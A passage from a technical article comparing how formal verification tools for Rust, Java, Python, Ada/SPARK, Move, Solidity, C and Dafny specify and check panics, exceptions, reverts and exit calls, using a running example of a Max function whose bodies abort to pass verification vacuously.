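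Marking Max as `no_unwind` should catch this version, because Max would no longer be allowed to unwind but `give_up` still would. But if `give_up` ended the process with `process::exit`, it would not unwind, so both functions could correctly be marked `no_unwind`.

### How the other Rust tools compare

According to its project page, the Creusot verifier checks that code is safe from panics, overflows and assertion failures. Users add annotations only if they also want to prove that the code does the right thing. Creusot translates Rust into Coma, an intermediate language of the Why3 platform. According to Creusot's guide, Why3 then generates the proof obligations and sends them to SMT solvers.

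By default, Prusti also proves the absence of panics and overflows, showing that calls such as `panic!()` and `unreachable!()` can never run. A configuration flag turns off overflow checking and treats integers as unbounded, so a proof made with that flag does not rule out overflow panics. *The Prusti Project*, a 2022 paper by Astrauskas, Bílý and colleagues, also mentions a mode that does not check for panics, so that programmers can run Prusti on code without annotations. The paper notes that proving panic freedom generally requires only a few simple annotations, mostly preconditions.

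Whether hax tries to prove that code cannot panic depends on which theorem prover the user chooses. Hax translates Rust into the languages of several provers, and its developer, Cryspen, introduces panic freedom for two of them with the same example, a function that squares an 8-bit unsigned integer. In debug mode, the function panics for inputs of 16 or more, because 16 × 16 is 256 and the largest 8-bit unsigned integer is 255.

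With F\*, the proof fails immediately, because F\* cannot show that the product fits in 8 bits. Cryspen's F\* tutorial, *Panic freedom*, suggests either adding the precondition x < 16 or having the function return an `Option` that is empty for large inputs.

With Lean, the same function passes the type checker. The Lean version of Cryspen's *Panic freedom* explains that the translation represents each Rust function as a computation that may panic, so a possible panic is not an error. Hax generates a theorem to prove only when the programmer adds a postcondition, and that theorem includes panic freedom. If the postcondition is `true`, the theorem states only that the function returns, whatever the value. This is the second half of Sekerinski's split formula, wp(S, true, false).

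Max has a postcondition, so hax would generate a Lean theorem for body (b), and nobody could prove it. But the theorem initially has the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof, which Lean accepts with a warning, so the build would still succeed. Anyone who checked only whether the build had succeeded would not notice that the theorem was unproved.

The F\* version can mislead in a similar way. Cryspen's *Verifying a real world Rust crate* (2025) first runs F\* with the flag `--lax`, to check only that all dependencies are available. The output still reports that F\* has discharged all verification conditions. The build system also saves these results and keeps them when the user removes the flag. Cryspen calls this a dangerous flaw and tells users to delete the saved results before the real proof.

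| Tool | Does it prove panic freedom? | Body (b), with an explicit panic | What the user has to trust or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kani | by default, for the inputs the harness builds | fails | the harness, assumptions, unverified replacement functions, termination of recursion |
| Verus | common causes by default; all unwinding with `no_unwind` | fails unless `allow_panic` is on | every `assume` and `external_body` |
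| Creusot | by default | should fail | the translation to Coma, Why3 and the solvers |
| Prusti | by default; one mode skips it and a flag drops overflow checks | fails | the settings, the translation and its Viper back end |
| hax with F\* | by default | should fail | the translation, and that no `--lax` results remain |
| hax with Lean | only for functions with a postcondition | no proof exists, but `sorry` still builds | the translation, and that no `sorry` remains |

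Delmas and colleagues also mention Flux and Aeneas, but do not describe how either tool treats panics. Flux adds liquid types to Rust. These types carry logical conditions, such as an index being smaller than the length of an array, so they are well suited to ruling out out-of-range access. Aeneas, like hax, translates Rust for use in a theorem prover, so whether a proof covers panic freedom probably depends on the theorem the user states.

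### What panic freedom leaves out

A panic-free routine can still be wrong. Cryspen notes that replacing the multiplication in the squaring function with `wrapping_mul`, which wraps around on overflow, removes the panic but makes the square of 16 equal 0. Also, if Max returned an `Option` and its postcondition constrained only the case in which a value is present, a body that always returned `None` would be panic-free and satisfy the postcondition without finding a largest element. The contract therefore also has to state when `None` is allowed. For Max, it never is, because the precondition excludes empty arrays.

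The guarantee also depends on callers. Body (a) panics on an empty array, and nothing prevents unverified code from passing it one. Verus's guide therefore recommends that functions open to unverified callers have no preconditions, and Verus's `-V check-safe-api` option checks whether unverified code can use a library safely. A programmer can also wrap a verified function in one that tests the precondition at run time. The wrapper's contract should specify what it does when the test fails.

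A proof can also miss panics in unverified code that the routine calls. Kani does not model calls into other languages unless the user replaces the called function with a stand-in, and it does not check an ordinary stand-in against the original. If the original can panic and the stand-in cannot, Kani will not report that panic.

Unsafe Rust, in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks, can cause panics in the safe code around it. *A Tale of Two Case Studies* (Tafese, 2025) gives a program that computes the number 10 with unsafe pointer arithmetic, then uses it in safe code to index an array of five elements. To predict the resulting panic, a verifier has to model how pointers work in memory.

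When a memory allocation fails or a thread overruns its stack, Rust's standard library normally kills the process without panicking or unwinding, so `catch_unwind` cannot help. For example, a recursive Max that compares the first element with the largest of the rest would be correct and panic-free, and it would provably terminate because each call receives a shorter array. But it may need stack space for every element, so a long enough array would kill the process.

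Checking the compiled program instead of the source does not necessarily close this gap. *CHC-based Automated Verification of WebAssembly Programs* (Yagi, Sakayori and Kobayashi, 2026) presents a prototype that checks WebAssembly, a low-level format that Rust can compile to. The prototype treats errors as `unreachable` instructions and tries to prove that no execution reaches one. Rust's panic handlers compile to so much code that the prototype first has to remove the parts that only build error messages. It also assumes that memory can be any size, so a successful proof does not cover running out of memory.

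## Exceptions and reverts with their own contracts

Panic freedom is the right goal for a routine that should never abort, but many routines abort on purpose. A Java method may throw an exception when its arguments are invalid, and a blockchain token contract cancels a transfer that exceeds the sender's balance. Such a routine's contract should state when it may abort and what must be true if it does. In the two-exit formula, this means choosing an R between the extremes of false and true.

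### Java: ensures, signals and signals_only

The Java Modeling Language (JML) lets programmers write contracts in special comments, which verifiers such as OpenJML and KeY can check. Max looks like this:

```java
//@ requires a.length > 0;
//@ ensures (\exists int i; 0 <= i < a.length; a[i] == \result);
//@ ensures (\forall int i; 0 <= i < a.length; a[i] <= \result);
public int max(int[] a) { ... }
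```

The `requires` and `ensures` clauses work as in Dafny. Cok, Leavens and Ulbrich (2026), in *JML Reference Manual*, describe two further clauses for exceptions:

- `signals (E e) P` means that if the method ends by throwing an exception of type E, then P must be true.
- `signals_only` lists the types of exception that the method may throw.

Both clauses have permissive defaults. Leaving out `signals` is the same as writing `signals (Exception) true`, which imposes no condition. Leaving out `signals_only` permits every exception that the method's Java header declares, plus `RuntimeException`, which includes null-pointer and array-index errors. With these defaults, the contract above permits body (b) written as `throw new RuntimeException();`.

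OpenJML is stricter than this in some cases. In one of its tutorial examples, a method returns `a[i]` and has a postcondition but no other clauses. OpenJML reports three possible failures: the array may be null, and the index may be negative or too large. It reports them because, under a further default, it treats an exception as an error if a line of code may throw it, no surrounding code catches it, and the method's specification does not declare it.

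A programmer can override this with a comment at the end of the line. `forbid` requires a proof that the exception cannot occur, `allow` makes the verifier follow the exception to its handler or to the method's `signals` clauses, and `ignore` makes it assume that the exception never happens. Cok and colleagues classify these comments as experimental and warn that `ignore` can make a result unsound. The manual does not make clear whether the strict default for lines also overrides the permissive default for `signals_only` when the code contains an explicit `throw`.

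It is safer to rule out exceptions in the contract, by starting it with a heading:

```java
//@ public normal_behavior
//@   requires a.length > 0;
//@   ensures ...
```

`normal_behavior` is shorthand for `signals (Exception e) false` and `signals_only \nothing`. This sets R to false for exceptions, so bodies (b) and (c) fail. JML also requires termination unless a `diverges` clause permits otherwise, so this contract comes close to total correctness.

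JML does not specify behaviour for Java's `Error` types, such as `OutOfMemoryError` and `StackOverflowError`, because programs can rarely recover from them. But Java code can also throw an `Error` deliberately. `normal_behavior`, read literally, does not restrict a Max whose body is `throw new Error();`, so anyone relying on it should test how their verifier handles that case.

### Requiring an exception

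The heading `exceptional_behavior` is the mirror image of `normal_behavior`. It stands for `ensures false`, so the method may not return normally. A contract can combine the two:

```java
//@ public normal_behavior
//@   requires a.length > 0;
//@   ensures ...
//@ also public exceptional_behavior
//@   requires a.length == 0;
//@   signals_only IllegalArgumentException;
```

Callers may now pass any array. Max must return the largest element of a non-empty one and throw `IllegalArgumentException` for an empty one. OpenJML's *Multiple Behaviors* tutorial also pairs a normal case with an exceptional one, for a method that checks whether two indices lie within an array. It also describes how cases can conflict. If one case requires a certain exception for a null array and another requires a different exception for a bad index, no method can satisfy the contract, because an input with both faults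 would require it to throw both exceptions.

Sometimes a programmer wants to forbid callers from passing an empty array to Max, but still wants Max to check for one in case an unverified caller does. If the contract covers only the normal case, the verifier assumes that the array is not empty, so it treats the code that throws the exception as unreachable and never checks it. Cok and colleagues point out that error paths get less testing than other code and have more bugs. JML therefore has a `recommends ... else` clause, which requires the body to throw the exception for an empty array, while verified callers must still prove that their arrays are not empty.

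### Stricter defaults in Nagini, Why3 and SPARK

Nagini, a verifier for Python, uses `Requires` and `Ensures` for the normal contract and `Exsures` for exceptions. For example, `Exsures(ValueError, len(a) == 0)` permits a `ValueError` only if the list is empty. A method may raise only the exceptions that its contract declares, so without an `Exsures`, body (b) fails verification.

In Why3, an exception's postcondition goes in a clause such as `raises { Empty -> length a = 0 }`, and a function must declare every exception that can escape from it. The postcondition can also constrain the data the exception carries. In Debian's copy of *exceptions.mlw*, one of Why3's own test files, a function that takes an integer i may raise a certain exception only if i is 0 and the exception carries i.

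Inria's bug report *Bad contract for local function inside recursive functions* shows why the declaration matters. The contract of a recursive function `e` allows it to raise the exception `TODO` only if its argument is 1. For any other argument, `e` calls a local helper, which calls `e 1`. The call `e 2` therefore ends with `TODO`, in breach of the contract. Why3 should have forced the helper to declare `TODO` but did not, so the helper's contract omitted the exception.

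SPARK is a subset of Ada designed for verification, and its verifier is GNATprove. According to AdaCore's *Subprogram Contracts*, a procedure lists the exceptions it may raise under `Exceptional_Cases`, each with its own postcondition. For any exception not on the list, GNATprove must prove that the program never reaches the statement that raises it. Functions cannot have such a list, so Max written as an ordinary SPARK function is not allowed to raise any exception. If Max were instead a procedure that returned its result through a parameter, it could declare `Exceptional_Cases => (Too_Long => A'Length > 1000)`, and body (c) would pass.

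The list covers only exceptions that the code raises explicitly. GNATprove always tries to prove that built-in checks, such as overflow checks, never fail. In AdaCore's example of a forbidden shortcut, a procedure adds 1 to every element of an array and lists `Constraint_Error`, Ada's exception for a failed range check, as a permitted ending. GNATprove still reports the possible overflow and can warn that the exceptional case is unreachable.

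The accepted version tests each element and raises its own exception, `Overflow`, if the element already has the largest possible value. Its contract has two parts:

- The exceptional postcondition requires that a variable named `Index` point to an element that had the largest value.
- The normal postcondition requires that no element had the largest value, and that every element is now greater by 1.

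The exceptional part of the contract prevents the procedure from raising `Overflow` without cause, and the normal part prevents it from returning when there was a cause. GNATprove can also use this contract to check callers, proving that the exception never occurs in a caller whose precondition excludes the largest value.

The exceptional postcondition refers to `Index` and the array's old contents, but not to its new contents. Ada compilers may pass such an array by copy or by reference, so after an exception the caller may see the old elements or a mixture of old and new ones. SPARK therefore rejects any exceptional postcondition about the new contents unless the declaration forces the compiler to pass the array by reference.

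### Move: conditions for an abort

A blockchain avoids the problem of half-finished changes. Move is a language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. According to the Movement Labs documentation, when a Move program aborts, the system undoes every change the transaction has made, and no code can catch the abort and continue. Because an abort leaves no new state to describe, its specification only has to state which inputs and starting states cause it.

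The Move Prover's clause for this is `aborts_if`. Max in Move might have this specification:

```move
spec max {
    aborts_if len(v) == 0;
    ensures exists i in 0..len(v): v[i] == result;
    ensures forall i in 0..len(v): v[i] <= result;
}
```

The exact meaning depends on the settings, which Aptos' *Move Specification Language* describes:

- By default, the function must abort if and only if the condition is true. If there are several `aborts_if` clauses, at least one of their conditions must be true.
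- With the setting `aborts_if_is_partial`, the function must abort whenever the condition is true, but it may also abort at other times.
- Without any `aborts_if` clause, the function may abort whenever it likes.
- With the setting `aborts_if_is_strict`, a function without an `aborts_if` clause may never abort, as if it had the clause `aborts_if false`.

The default is demanding even for a counter. The function `increment` aborts if no counter exists at the given address, so its author writes a clause for that. Verification still fails, because the function also aborts when an 8-bit counter has reached 255. The author has to add a second clause for the overflow.

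The prover's own tests, reproduced in Rust Digger's *aborts if*, use a function that aborts when x is 2 or 3. By default, the prover rejects the clause `aborts_if x == 2`. The error shown in Rust Digger describes an abort "not covered by any of the `aborts_if` clauses". Under the partial setting, the prover accepts this clause but still rejects `aborts_if x == 4`, since the function returns normally when x is 4.

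For Max, the default with the clause above accepts body (a), which aborts only on an empty vector, and rejects (b) and (c). The partial setting accepts all three, since each aborts on an empty vector. Without the `aborts_if` clause, all three pass again, and only the strict setting (or a separate flag for functions that always abort, described in CertiK's *The Move Prover*) would catch body (b). The strict setting would also reject (a), unless a precondition required the vector to be non-empty.

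Aptos advises against the partial setting for public functions whose specifications are final, because verification would still succeed if someone later changed the code to abort in new situations. Adding the length limit that turns body (a) into body (c) is one such change.

A contract can also restrict an abort's numeric code. `aborts_if !exists<Counter>(addr) with 3` requires code 3 when the counter is missing. The constant `EXECUTION_FAILURE` stands for failures such as overflow and division by zero. A specification can therefore distinguish deliberate aborts from accidental ones, although body (b) could still abort with the right code.

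Like Verus's guide, Aptos recommends against preconditions on public functions, which unverified code may call. An `aborts_if` clause also describes what happens when unverified code calls the function.

### "Aborts if" and "aborts only if"

Ordinary documentation often has sentences such as "throws an exception if the array is empty". Readers usually take this to mean that the method throws for empty arrays and for no others. That combines two separate claims about a condition C:

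- The routine aborts only if C. Whenever it aborts, C was true.
- The routine aborts if C. Whenever C was true, it aborts.

JML's `signals`, Nagini's `Exsures`, Why3's `raises` and SPARK's `Exceptional_Cases` all mean "aborts only if". Cok and colleagues note that a method need not throw when its `signals` condition is true. Move's partial setting means "aborts if", and its default means "aborts if and only if".

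The table applies these claims to Max on non-empty arrays of length N.

| Contract | (a) correct loop | (b) always aborts | (c) aborts above 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| aborts only if false | passes | fails | fails |
| aborts only if N > 1000 | passes | fails | passes |
| aborts if false | passes | passes | passes |
| aborts if N > 1000 | fails | passes | passes |
| aborts if and only if N > 1000 | fails | fails | passes |

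"Aborts only if C" excludes body (b) if C is false for at least one allowed array, and excludes (c) if C is false for at least one array of more than 1,000 elements. "Aborts if C" never excludes (b), because a routine that always aborts also aborts when C is true. It excludes (c) only if C is true for some array for which (c) returns a result. For example, "aborts if N > 500" excludes (c) because (c) returns a result for an array of 600 elements.

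This is because, for a routine that eventually stops, "aborts if C" means the same as the ordinary postcondition `ensures !C`, which body (b) satisfies like any other `ensures` clause. "Aborts only if C" limits when the routine may abort and corresponds to setting R to C.

SPARK's newer aspect `Exit_Cases` can express both claims. Sourceware's *Aspect Exit_Cases* describes how it divides the possible inputs into cases and specifies how the routine may end in each one. GCC's *Pragma Exit_Cases* lists the permitted endings as `Normal_Return`, `Exception_Raised` (with or without a particular exception) and `Program_Exit`. For Max, the case `A'Length <= 1000 => Normal_Return` would exclude body (b), and `A'Length > 1000 => Exception_Raised` would exclude body (a).

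### Solidity: require and assert

Solidity is the main language for smart contracts on Ethereum. Its statements `require(B)` and `assert(B)` both test B at run time and revert if B is false, which undoes the changes made so far. A contract can catch the revert when an external call it makes fails this way, but the changes made by that call are still undone.

Solidity's compiler includes a verifier, the SMTChecker, which assumes each `require` condition and tries to prove each `assert` condition, according to Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*. If Max begins with `assert(a.length <= 1000)`, the SMTChecker should report an array of 1,001 elements as a counterexample. It should report nothing if the programmer uses `require` instead, although the compiled function rejects the same arrays. If the first statement is `require(false)`, any later `assert` holds because no execution reaches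 it.

Solidity's `require` works like Dafny's `expect`, despite its similar name to Dafny's `requires`. It is part of the function body, and callers don't have to prove that its condition holds, so whoever writes the body also decides which inputs the function will accept. This is reasonable for a public function, which must be able to reject bad calls. But it means that proving all the assertions in a Solidity function is no evidence that the function ever succeeds.

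### A token transfer that always reverts

The Certora Prover checks smart contracts against rules that users write in a separate file. A rule is like a test, except that the prover considers every possible value of its variables. According to Certora's documentation, `require` in a rule excludes cases where its condition is false, and `assert` states what must be true in the remaining cases.

By default, the prover also ignores every path on which the contract reverts, including reverts due to overflow, as Certora's *Vacuity* explains. Consider a token whose transfer function does nothing but revert:

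```solidity
contract Token {
    mapping(address => uint256) public balanceOf;

    function transfer(address to, uint256 amount) external {
        revert();
    }
}
```

A natural rule for transfers is that the sender's balance falls by the amount and the receiver's balance rises by it:

```cvl
rule transferMovesTokens(address to, uint256 amount) {
    env e;
    require to != e.msg.sender;

    mathint senderBefore = balanceOf(e, e.msg.sender);
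    mathint receiverBefore = balanceOf(e, to);

    transfer(e, to, amount);

    mathint senderAfter = balanceOf(e, e.msg.sender);
    mathint receiverAfter = balanceOf(e, to);
    assert senderAfter == senderBefore - amount;
    assert receiverAfter == receiverBefore + amount;
}
```

Here `e` holds details of the call, such as the sender's address, and `mathint` is an integer of unlimited size. The rule passes for the broken token. Every call to `transfer` reverts, so the prover discards every path before it reaches the assertions.

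A rule can end up with no paths to check even if the contract has no such fault. Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, an older page, gives a rule that ends with `assert false` and still passes. The rule calls two different functions with the same raw data, but the first four bytes identify the function, so no data can fit both calls. An optional sanity check can flag rules like this one.

To include reverting paths, the user writes `transfer@withrevert(e, to, amount)`, and the variable `lastReverted` records whether the call reverted. Adding `@withrevert` alone makes the rule too strict, because a correct token should revert when the sender's balance is too low. The revert leaves the balances unchanged, so the assertions fail. RareSkills describes a similar failure for a function that adds two numbers. If the sum is too large, the call reverts and the rule's variable for the result can have any value,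 so the prover finds one that is not the sum.

The obvious correction is to check the balances only if the call succeeded, by putting `!lastReverted =>` before each assertion. A correct token then passes, but so does the broken one, because this merely spells out what the prover did by default. The rule also needs an assertion about when a revert is acceptable:

```cvl
rule transferMovesTokensOrHasReason(address to, uint256 amount) {
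    env e;
    require to != e.msg.sender;
    require e.msg.value == 0;

    mathint senderBefore = balanceOf(e, e.msg.sender);
    mathint receiverBefore = balanceOf(e, to);

    transfer@withrevert(e, to, amount);
    bool reverted = lastReverted;

    mathint senderAfter = balanceOf(e, e.msg.sender);
    mathint receiverAfter = balanceOf(e, to);

    assert reverted => (amount > senderBefore
                        || receiverBefore + amount > max_uint256);
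    assert !reverted => (senderAfter == senderBefore - amount
                         && receiverAfter == receiverBefore + amount);
}
```

The first assertion is an "aborts only if" claim. The transfer may revert only if the sender has too few tokens or the receiver's balance would overflow. The broken token violates it when, for example, the sender has 10 tokens and tries to send 5 to someone who has none. A token that reverted on any transfer of more than 1,000 tokens, in the manner of body (c), would also violate it.

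The rule needs no separate "aborts if" assertion. If a transfer of 10 tokens succeeded for a sender who had only 5, the second assertion would require a balance of −5, which an unsigned integer cannot represent. The condition `e.msg.value == 0` is there because `transfer` reverts if a call includes any Ether, the currency of Ethereum.

The rule saves `lastReverted` in a variable immediately, because every later call to the contract overwrites it, including those that read the balances. Certora's *prover changelog* records that using `lastReverted` after a call without `@withrevert` led to incorrect specifications. The prover now rejects such rules with an error.

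The list of acceptable reasons needs as much care as the rest of the rule. Many tokens have a `paused` flag that blocks all transfers, and their rule would need `|| paused` in the first assertion. Suppose the contract sets this flag at deployment and has no function to clear it. The rule would still pass, because the prover also considers states where the flag is off and transfers work correctly. The real token would never reach such a state, so every transfer would revert.

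## Exit calls and functions that never return

After an exception or a revert, other code continues to run, and a contract can describe the state in which that code runs. An exit call ends the whole process, so the main thing a contract can still describe is the status number that the operating system receives.

### What an exit call does

Rust's exit call, `std::process::exit`, ends every thread in the process. According to Rust's *Function exit*, it runs no destructors (the clean-up code attached to values) on any thread's stack. The call doesn't unwind the stack, so `catch_unwind` can't catch it. Rust does run exit handlers, which are functions the program registered earlier to run when the process ends.

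An exit call can also report success. By convention, status 0 means that a program succeeded, so a Max that calls `process::exit(0)` looks successful to any script that checks only the status. A nonzero argument can have the same effect, because most Unix-like systems keep only its lowest eight bits. For example, `process::exit(0x0100)` passes 256 but gives status 0 on Linux.

In C, `exit` and `abort()` both end the program without returning to the caller. CS50's *exit* describes `exit` as "normal process termination". It runs the registered exit handlers in reverse order of registration. `abort()` skips them and raises the signal SIGABRT, as Sourceware's *Aborting a Program* explains. A program can intercept the signal, but if its signal handler does not end the process, `abort()` restores the default action and raises the signal again. The parent process can see that a signal killed the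 program, so `abort()` is harder to mistake for success than `exit(0)`.

Python's `sys.exit` raises the exception `SystemExit`, which runs `finally` blocks as it propagates and ends the program only if nothing catches it. A bare `except:` catches it, but a handler for `Exception` does not, because `SystemExit` is not a subclass of `Exception`. Python's immediate exit call is `os._exit`.

| Ending | Clean-up | Can the program carry on? | What the parent process sees |
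|---|---|---|---|
| Rust panic that unwinds | destructors run | yes, after `catch_unwind` or in another thread | a failure status if the main thread panics |
| Rust `process::exit(n)` | exit handlers only | no | n, usually cut to eight bits on Unix |
| C `exit(n)` | exit handlers only | no | n, cut to eight bits on Unix |
| C `abort()` | no exit handlers | not if the signal handler simply returns | death by a signal |
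| Python `sys.exit(n)` | `finally` blocks run | yes, if something catches `SystemExit` | n, if nothing catches it |

A verifier can almost safely ignore exit calls in Rust and C, because no handler can catch them and let the program continue. It can't safely ignore `sys.exit`, which can be caught. Exit handlers are still a risk, since they may read data that the interrupted code left half-updated. Rust therefore requires every exit handler to be safe to run at any time.

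### Types and postconditions for functions that never return

Rust gives `process::exit` the return type `!`, which has no values. The compiler accepts an expression of this type wherever it expects another type, so this version of body (b) compiles:

```rust
fn max(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    std::process::exit(0)
}
```

`panic!()` and `loop {}` also have type `!`, so the type shows that control does not come back but not why.

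Languages differ in how they enforce such a declaration. Rust's compiler rejects a function declared with `!` if its body could reach the end. In Ada, a procedure marked `No_Return` that returns anyway raises the exception `Program_Error` at the point of the call, according to AdaCore's *Ada Reference Manual (Ada 2022)*. In C, `noreturn` is only a promise by the programmer, and the behaviour is undefined if the function returns.

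In a contract, the equivalent of `!` is the postcondition `false`. A verifier can check it if the function has a body. But an exit call ends in operating-system code that the verifier cannot read, so programmers usually declare it without a body. In Dafny:

```dafny
method {:extern} {:axiom} Exit(status: int)
  ensures false

method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  // ... both ensures clauses as before
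{
  Exit(0);
}
```

The attribute `{:extern}` means that code in another language implements the method, and with `{:axiom}` the programmer acknowledges that Dafny accepts the contract without proof. Body (b) should therefore verify, as it does in Verus with `give_up`, although Max itself contains no `assume` or `expect`.

The proof of Max depends on one unverified assumption, that `Exit` never returns. If the assumption is true, the proof is a vacuous pass. But a programmer could attach the same postcondition to an external method that writes a line to a log file. That method would return, and Max would then return whatever m contained, perhaps 0 for the array [3, 5]. This is worse than a vacuous pass because the caller would rely on a wrong answer. Dafny would accept Max in both cases, so a reviewer has to know what the external method does.

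A correct declaration that a function never returns can also become false later. Test suites often replace an exit call with a stand-in that records the status and returns, so that the call doesn't end the test runner. The code after the call then runs, even though the verifier treated it as unreachable.

### CBMC and the competition convention

CBMC is a model checker for C that searches for inputs that make an assertion fail. Users can restrict the search by passing a condition to `__CPROVER_assume`. If the condition is false, "the execution aborts without failure", according to the CProver manual.

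CBMC reportedly models both `exit` and `abort()` as `__CPROVER_assume(0)`, which amounts to setting R to true for them. A regression program in Debian's copy of CBMC 5.10 is consistent with this. It calls `exit(1)` if x is 10, and then reaches `assert(0)` only if x is still 10, so the assertion can fail only if `exit` returns. Any other model in which `exit` never returns would give the same result, so the program does not confirm that CBMC uses `__CPROVER_assume(0)`.

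This model makes sense for finding bugs, because no later assertion can fail once the process has ended, but it is misleading for anyone who wants to know whether Max produces a result. If a C version of Max only calls `exit(0)`, a test program that calls it and then asserts the postcondition will pass. The program will also pass with `assert(0)` in place of the postcondition, so this substitution is a quick way to detect body (b). The check misses body (c) if the test program allows short arrays, because `assert(0)` then fails as it should.

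The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), an annual contest between verifiers, relies on a similar reading of `abort()`. Its programs express assumptions with a small helper function, which also appears in a verification task by Schüssele (2022):

```c
void assume_abort_if_not(int cond) {
  if (!cond) { abort(); }
}
```

Schüssele's program picks an arbitrary integer, uses the helper to assume the integer is not zero, allocates an array of that size and writes to the first element. A comment labels the program unsafe, evidently because the assumption still permits negative sizes. A verifier that reported every call to `abort()` as an error would also reject this program, but for the wrong reason, and it would reject safe programs that use the same helper.

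The convention keeps the programs ordinary C that any compiler can build and run. It works because the competition's organizers choose the assumptions. If the tool checks a generated `Max`, whoever wrote the body can also call `abort()`, and the verifier cannot distinguish a call that states an assumption about the inputs from one that avoids computing the answer.

### Does Kani inherit CBMC's treatment?

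It is unclear how Kani treats `process::exit`. Kani translates Rust into the program format that CBMC checks, and on Unix Rust implements `process::exit` with C's `exit`, so Kani could inherit CBMC's model of `exit`. If it does, a Rust body (b) that called `process::exit(0)` would pass vacuously, although the same body with `panic!()` fails.

But Kani might instead reject the call as unsupported before CBMC's model of `exit` matters, because of the limits on calls into other languages that Delmas and colleagues describe. Running the earlier harness `check_max` on this body would show whether it does in a particular version of Kani.

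### ACSL: a postcondition for the exit

Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, uses contracts written in the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language (ACSL). *ANSI/ISO C Specification Language* (Baudin, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026) traces ACSL back to JML through an earlier tool called Caduceus. C has no exceptions for a `signals` clause to describe, but ACSL has an `exits` clause for calls that end the process. The clause can refer to the status number as `\exit_status`.

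Frama-C users initially used a false postcondition as a workaround for `exit`. In 2009, a user reported on the Frama-C mailing list that they could not verify a program that called `exit`. Guillaume Melquiond explained that the tools no longer had the body of `exit` when they analysed `main`, only its empty specification. He suggested adding `ensures \false`, and the proof then succeeded.

Frama-C's library header later had the same postcondition for `exit` and `abort()`, and nothing about the status. Baudin (2019), in *[libC] fixes specification of abort and exit functions*, added the missing information. Without its labels, the new contract for `exit` has these two conditions:

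```c
/*@ exits \exit_status == status;
    ensures \false; */
```

The contract for `abort()` instead requires a status other than the one for success. In the two-exit formula, the `ensures` clause is Q and the `exits` clause is R.

In a test that Baudin added, a function only calls `exit(state)`, and its contract contains the postcondition `ensures \false` and the exit condition `exits \exit_status == state`. Frama-C's WP plugin, which computes weakest preconditions, generates four goals: one for the postcondition, one for the exit condition, and two for the claim that the function changes no memory. The plugin's built-in simplifier proves all four without an external solver. The postcondition goal becomes `true` because no path returns.

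For Max, the useful clause is the opposite one:

```c
/*@ requires n > 0 && \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    exits \false;
    ensures \exists integer i; 0 <= i < n && a[i] == \result;
    ensures \forall integer i; 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= \result; */
int max(const int *a, int n);
```

Body (b) now fails, because `exit(0)` ends the process and no status satisfies `\false`. The clause `exits n > 1000` would permit body (c) but still reject (b). A weaker clause, `exits \exit_status != 0`, would let (b) call `exit(1)` but not `exit(0)`, so Max could still abort.

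When a contract has no `exits` clause, Frama-C may add one, depending on which of several modes is in use. Users can choose the mode for `exits` separately. According to Frama-C's source code, ACSL mode adds `exits \false`, while Safe mode adds it for some functions and adds no clause for others. It is therefore safer to write `exits \false` explicitly than to depend on the mode.

The default matters in a different way for functions without a body. In one of its tests, Frama-C generates `exits \false` and `terminates \true` for such a function as well as for one whose body is available. With a body, `exits \false` is something to prove. Without one, the verifier has to believe it. Consider this version of Max:

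```c
void check_size(int n);   // no body and no contract

int max(const int *a, int n) {
  check_size(n);
  // ... then the loop of body (a)
}
```

If `check_size` ends the process when n exceeds 1,000, this is body (c). But with the generated clause, the verifier assumes that `check_size` never exits, so Max can pass even though its own contract contains `exits \false`. With the Dafny log method, the false assumption was the opposite one, that a function never returns.

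Another Frama-C analysis, the value analysis, estimates the values that variables can take and can detect the crudest cases. In Frama-C's *[value analysis] calls the system library function abort or exit will result* (2013), a user asks why it reports a function that calls `exit` or `abort()` as non-terminating, and the reply is that those functions are supposed to end the program. A similar report about Max would expose body (b). Body (c) returns on short arrays, so it would not normally trigger the report unless the analysis considered only long ones.

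### SPARK: declaring that a call may end the program

AdaCore's *Subprograms* requires a SPARK function without side effects to always return normally. Such a function cannot exit the program, so body (b) is not allowed as one, whatever its postcondition.

A procedure may end the program if it declares the aspect `Program_Exit`, with an optional condition that must hold when it does:

```ada
procedure Max (A : Int_Array; M : out Integer) with
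  Pre  => A'Length > 0,
  Post => ...,
  Program_Exit => A'Length > 1000;
```

This permits body (c) and rejects body (b), which would also exit on short arrays. Writing `Program_Exit` without a condition is the same as writing `True`, and would permit both.

The declaration also affects callers. If a caller has no `Program_Exit` aspect, GNATprove must show that Max does not exit during the call, which should be possible if the caller passes at most 1,000 elements. Otherwise the caller needs the aspect too, and so does each caller further up the call chain until GNATprove can rule out the exit.

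`Always_Terminates` does not provide this protection. AdaCore counts a procedure as complete if it returns, raises an exception or exits the program, so a procedure that exits immediately satisfies `Always_Terminates`.

SPARK also handles `No_Return` more strictly than Ada, which only raises an error at run time if the procedure returns. GNATprove checks in advance that it never does. According to AdaCore, the procedure must raise an exception, call another nonreturning procedure or loop forever on every input. AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts* explains that if the procedure has no body to check, its default termination contract is `False`, so callers cannot assume that it completes. An ordinary function that calls it should therefore fail verification, because GNATprove must prove that every call in such a function completes.

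A programmer can still write a misleading contract for foreign code. AdaCore calls a contract infeasible if some allowed input has no output that satisfies the postcondition. An imported function with the postcondition `False` is an extreme example, because no output can satisfy it. GNATprove assumes that imported functions return normally, so this contract can invalidate the proof of everything that calls the function, directly or indirectly.

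By default, GNATprove adds guards so that it uses a doubtful postcondition only for inputs on which the program calls the function. AdaCore warns that the guards protect only partially and slow down proofs, and users can switch them off. With `--proof-warnings=on`, GNATprove sometimes reveals the problem by marking reachable code as dead.

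## Runtime checks that the verifier assumes, such as Dafny's expect

Unlike a SPARK procedure, which must declare that it may end the program, a Dafny method can halt the program without declaring anything, by using the `expect` statement from bodies (b), (c) and (d). The condition of an `expect` is a checked assumption. The verifier assumes it is true, and the compiled program tests it and halts if it is false.

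A programmer can give `expect` a second argument, as in `expect i > 0, "i is positive"`. If the check fails, the program converts this argument to text and includes it in the error message. According to the Dafny user's guide, the message goes to standard output, so a script that captures that output also captures the message.

### How expect differs from assert and assume

| | `assert B` | `assume B` | `expect B` |
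|---|---|---|---|
| What Dafny must prove | B | nothing | nothing |
| What the verifier may use afterwards | B | B | B |
| What the compiled program does | nothing | nothing | tests B and halts if it is false |
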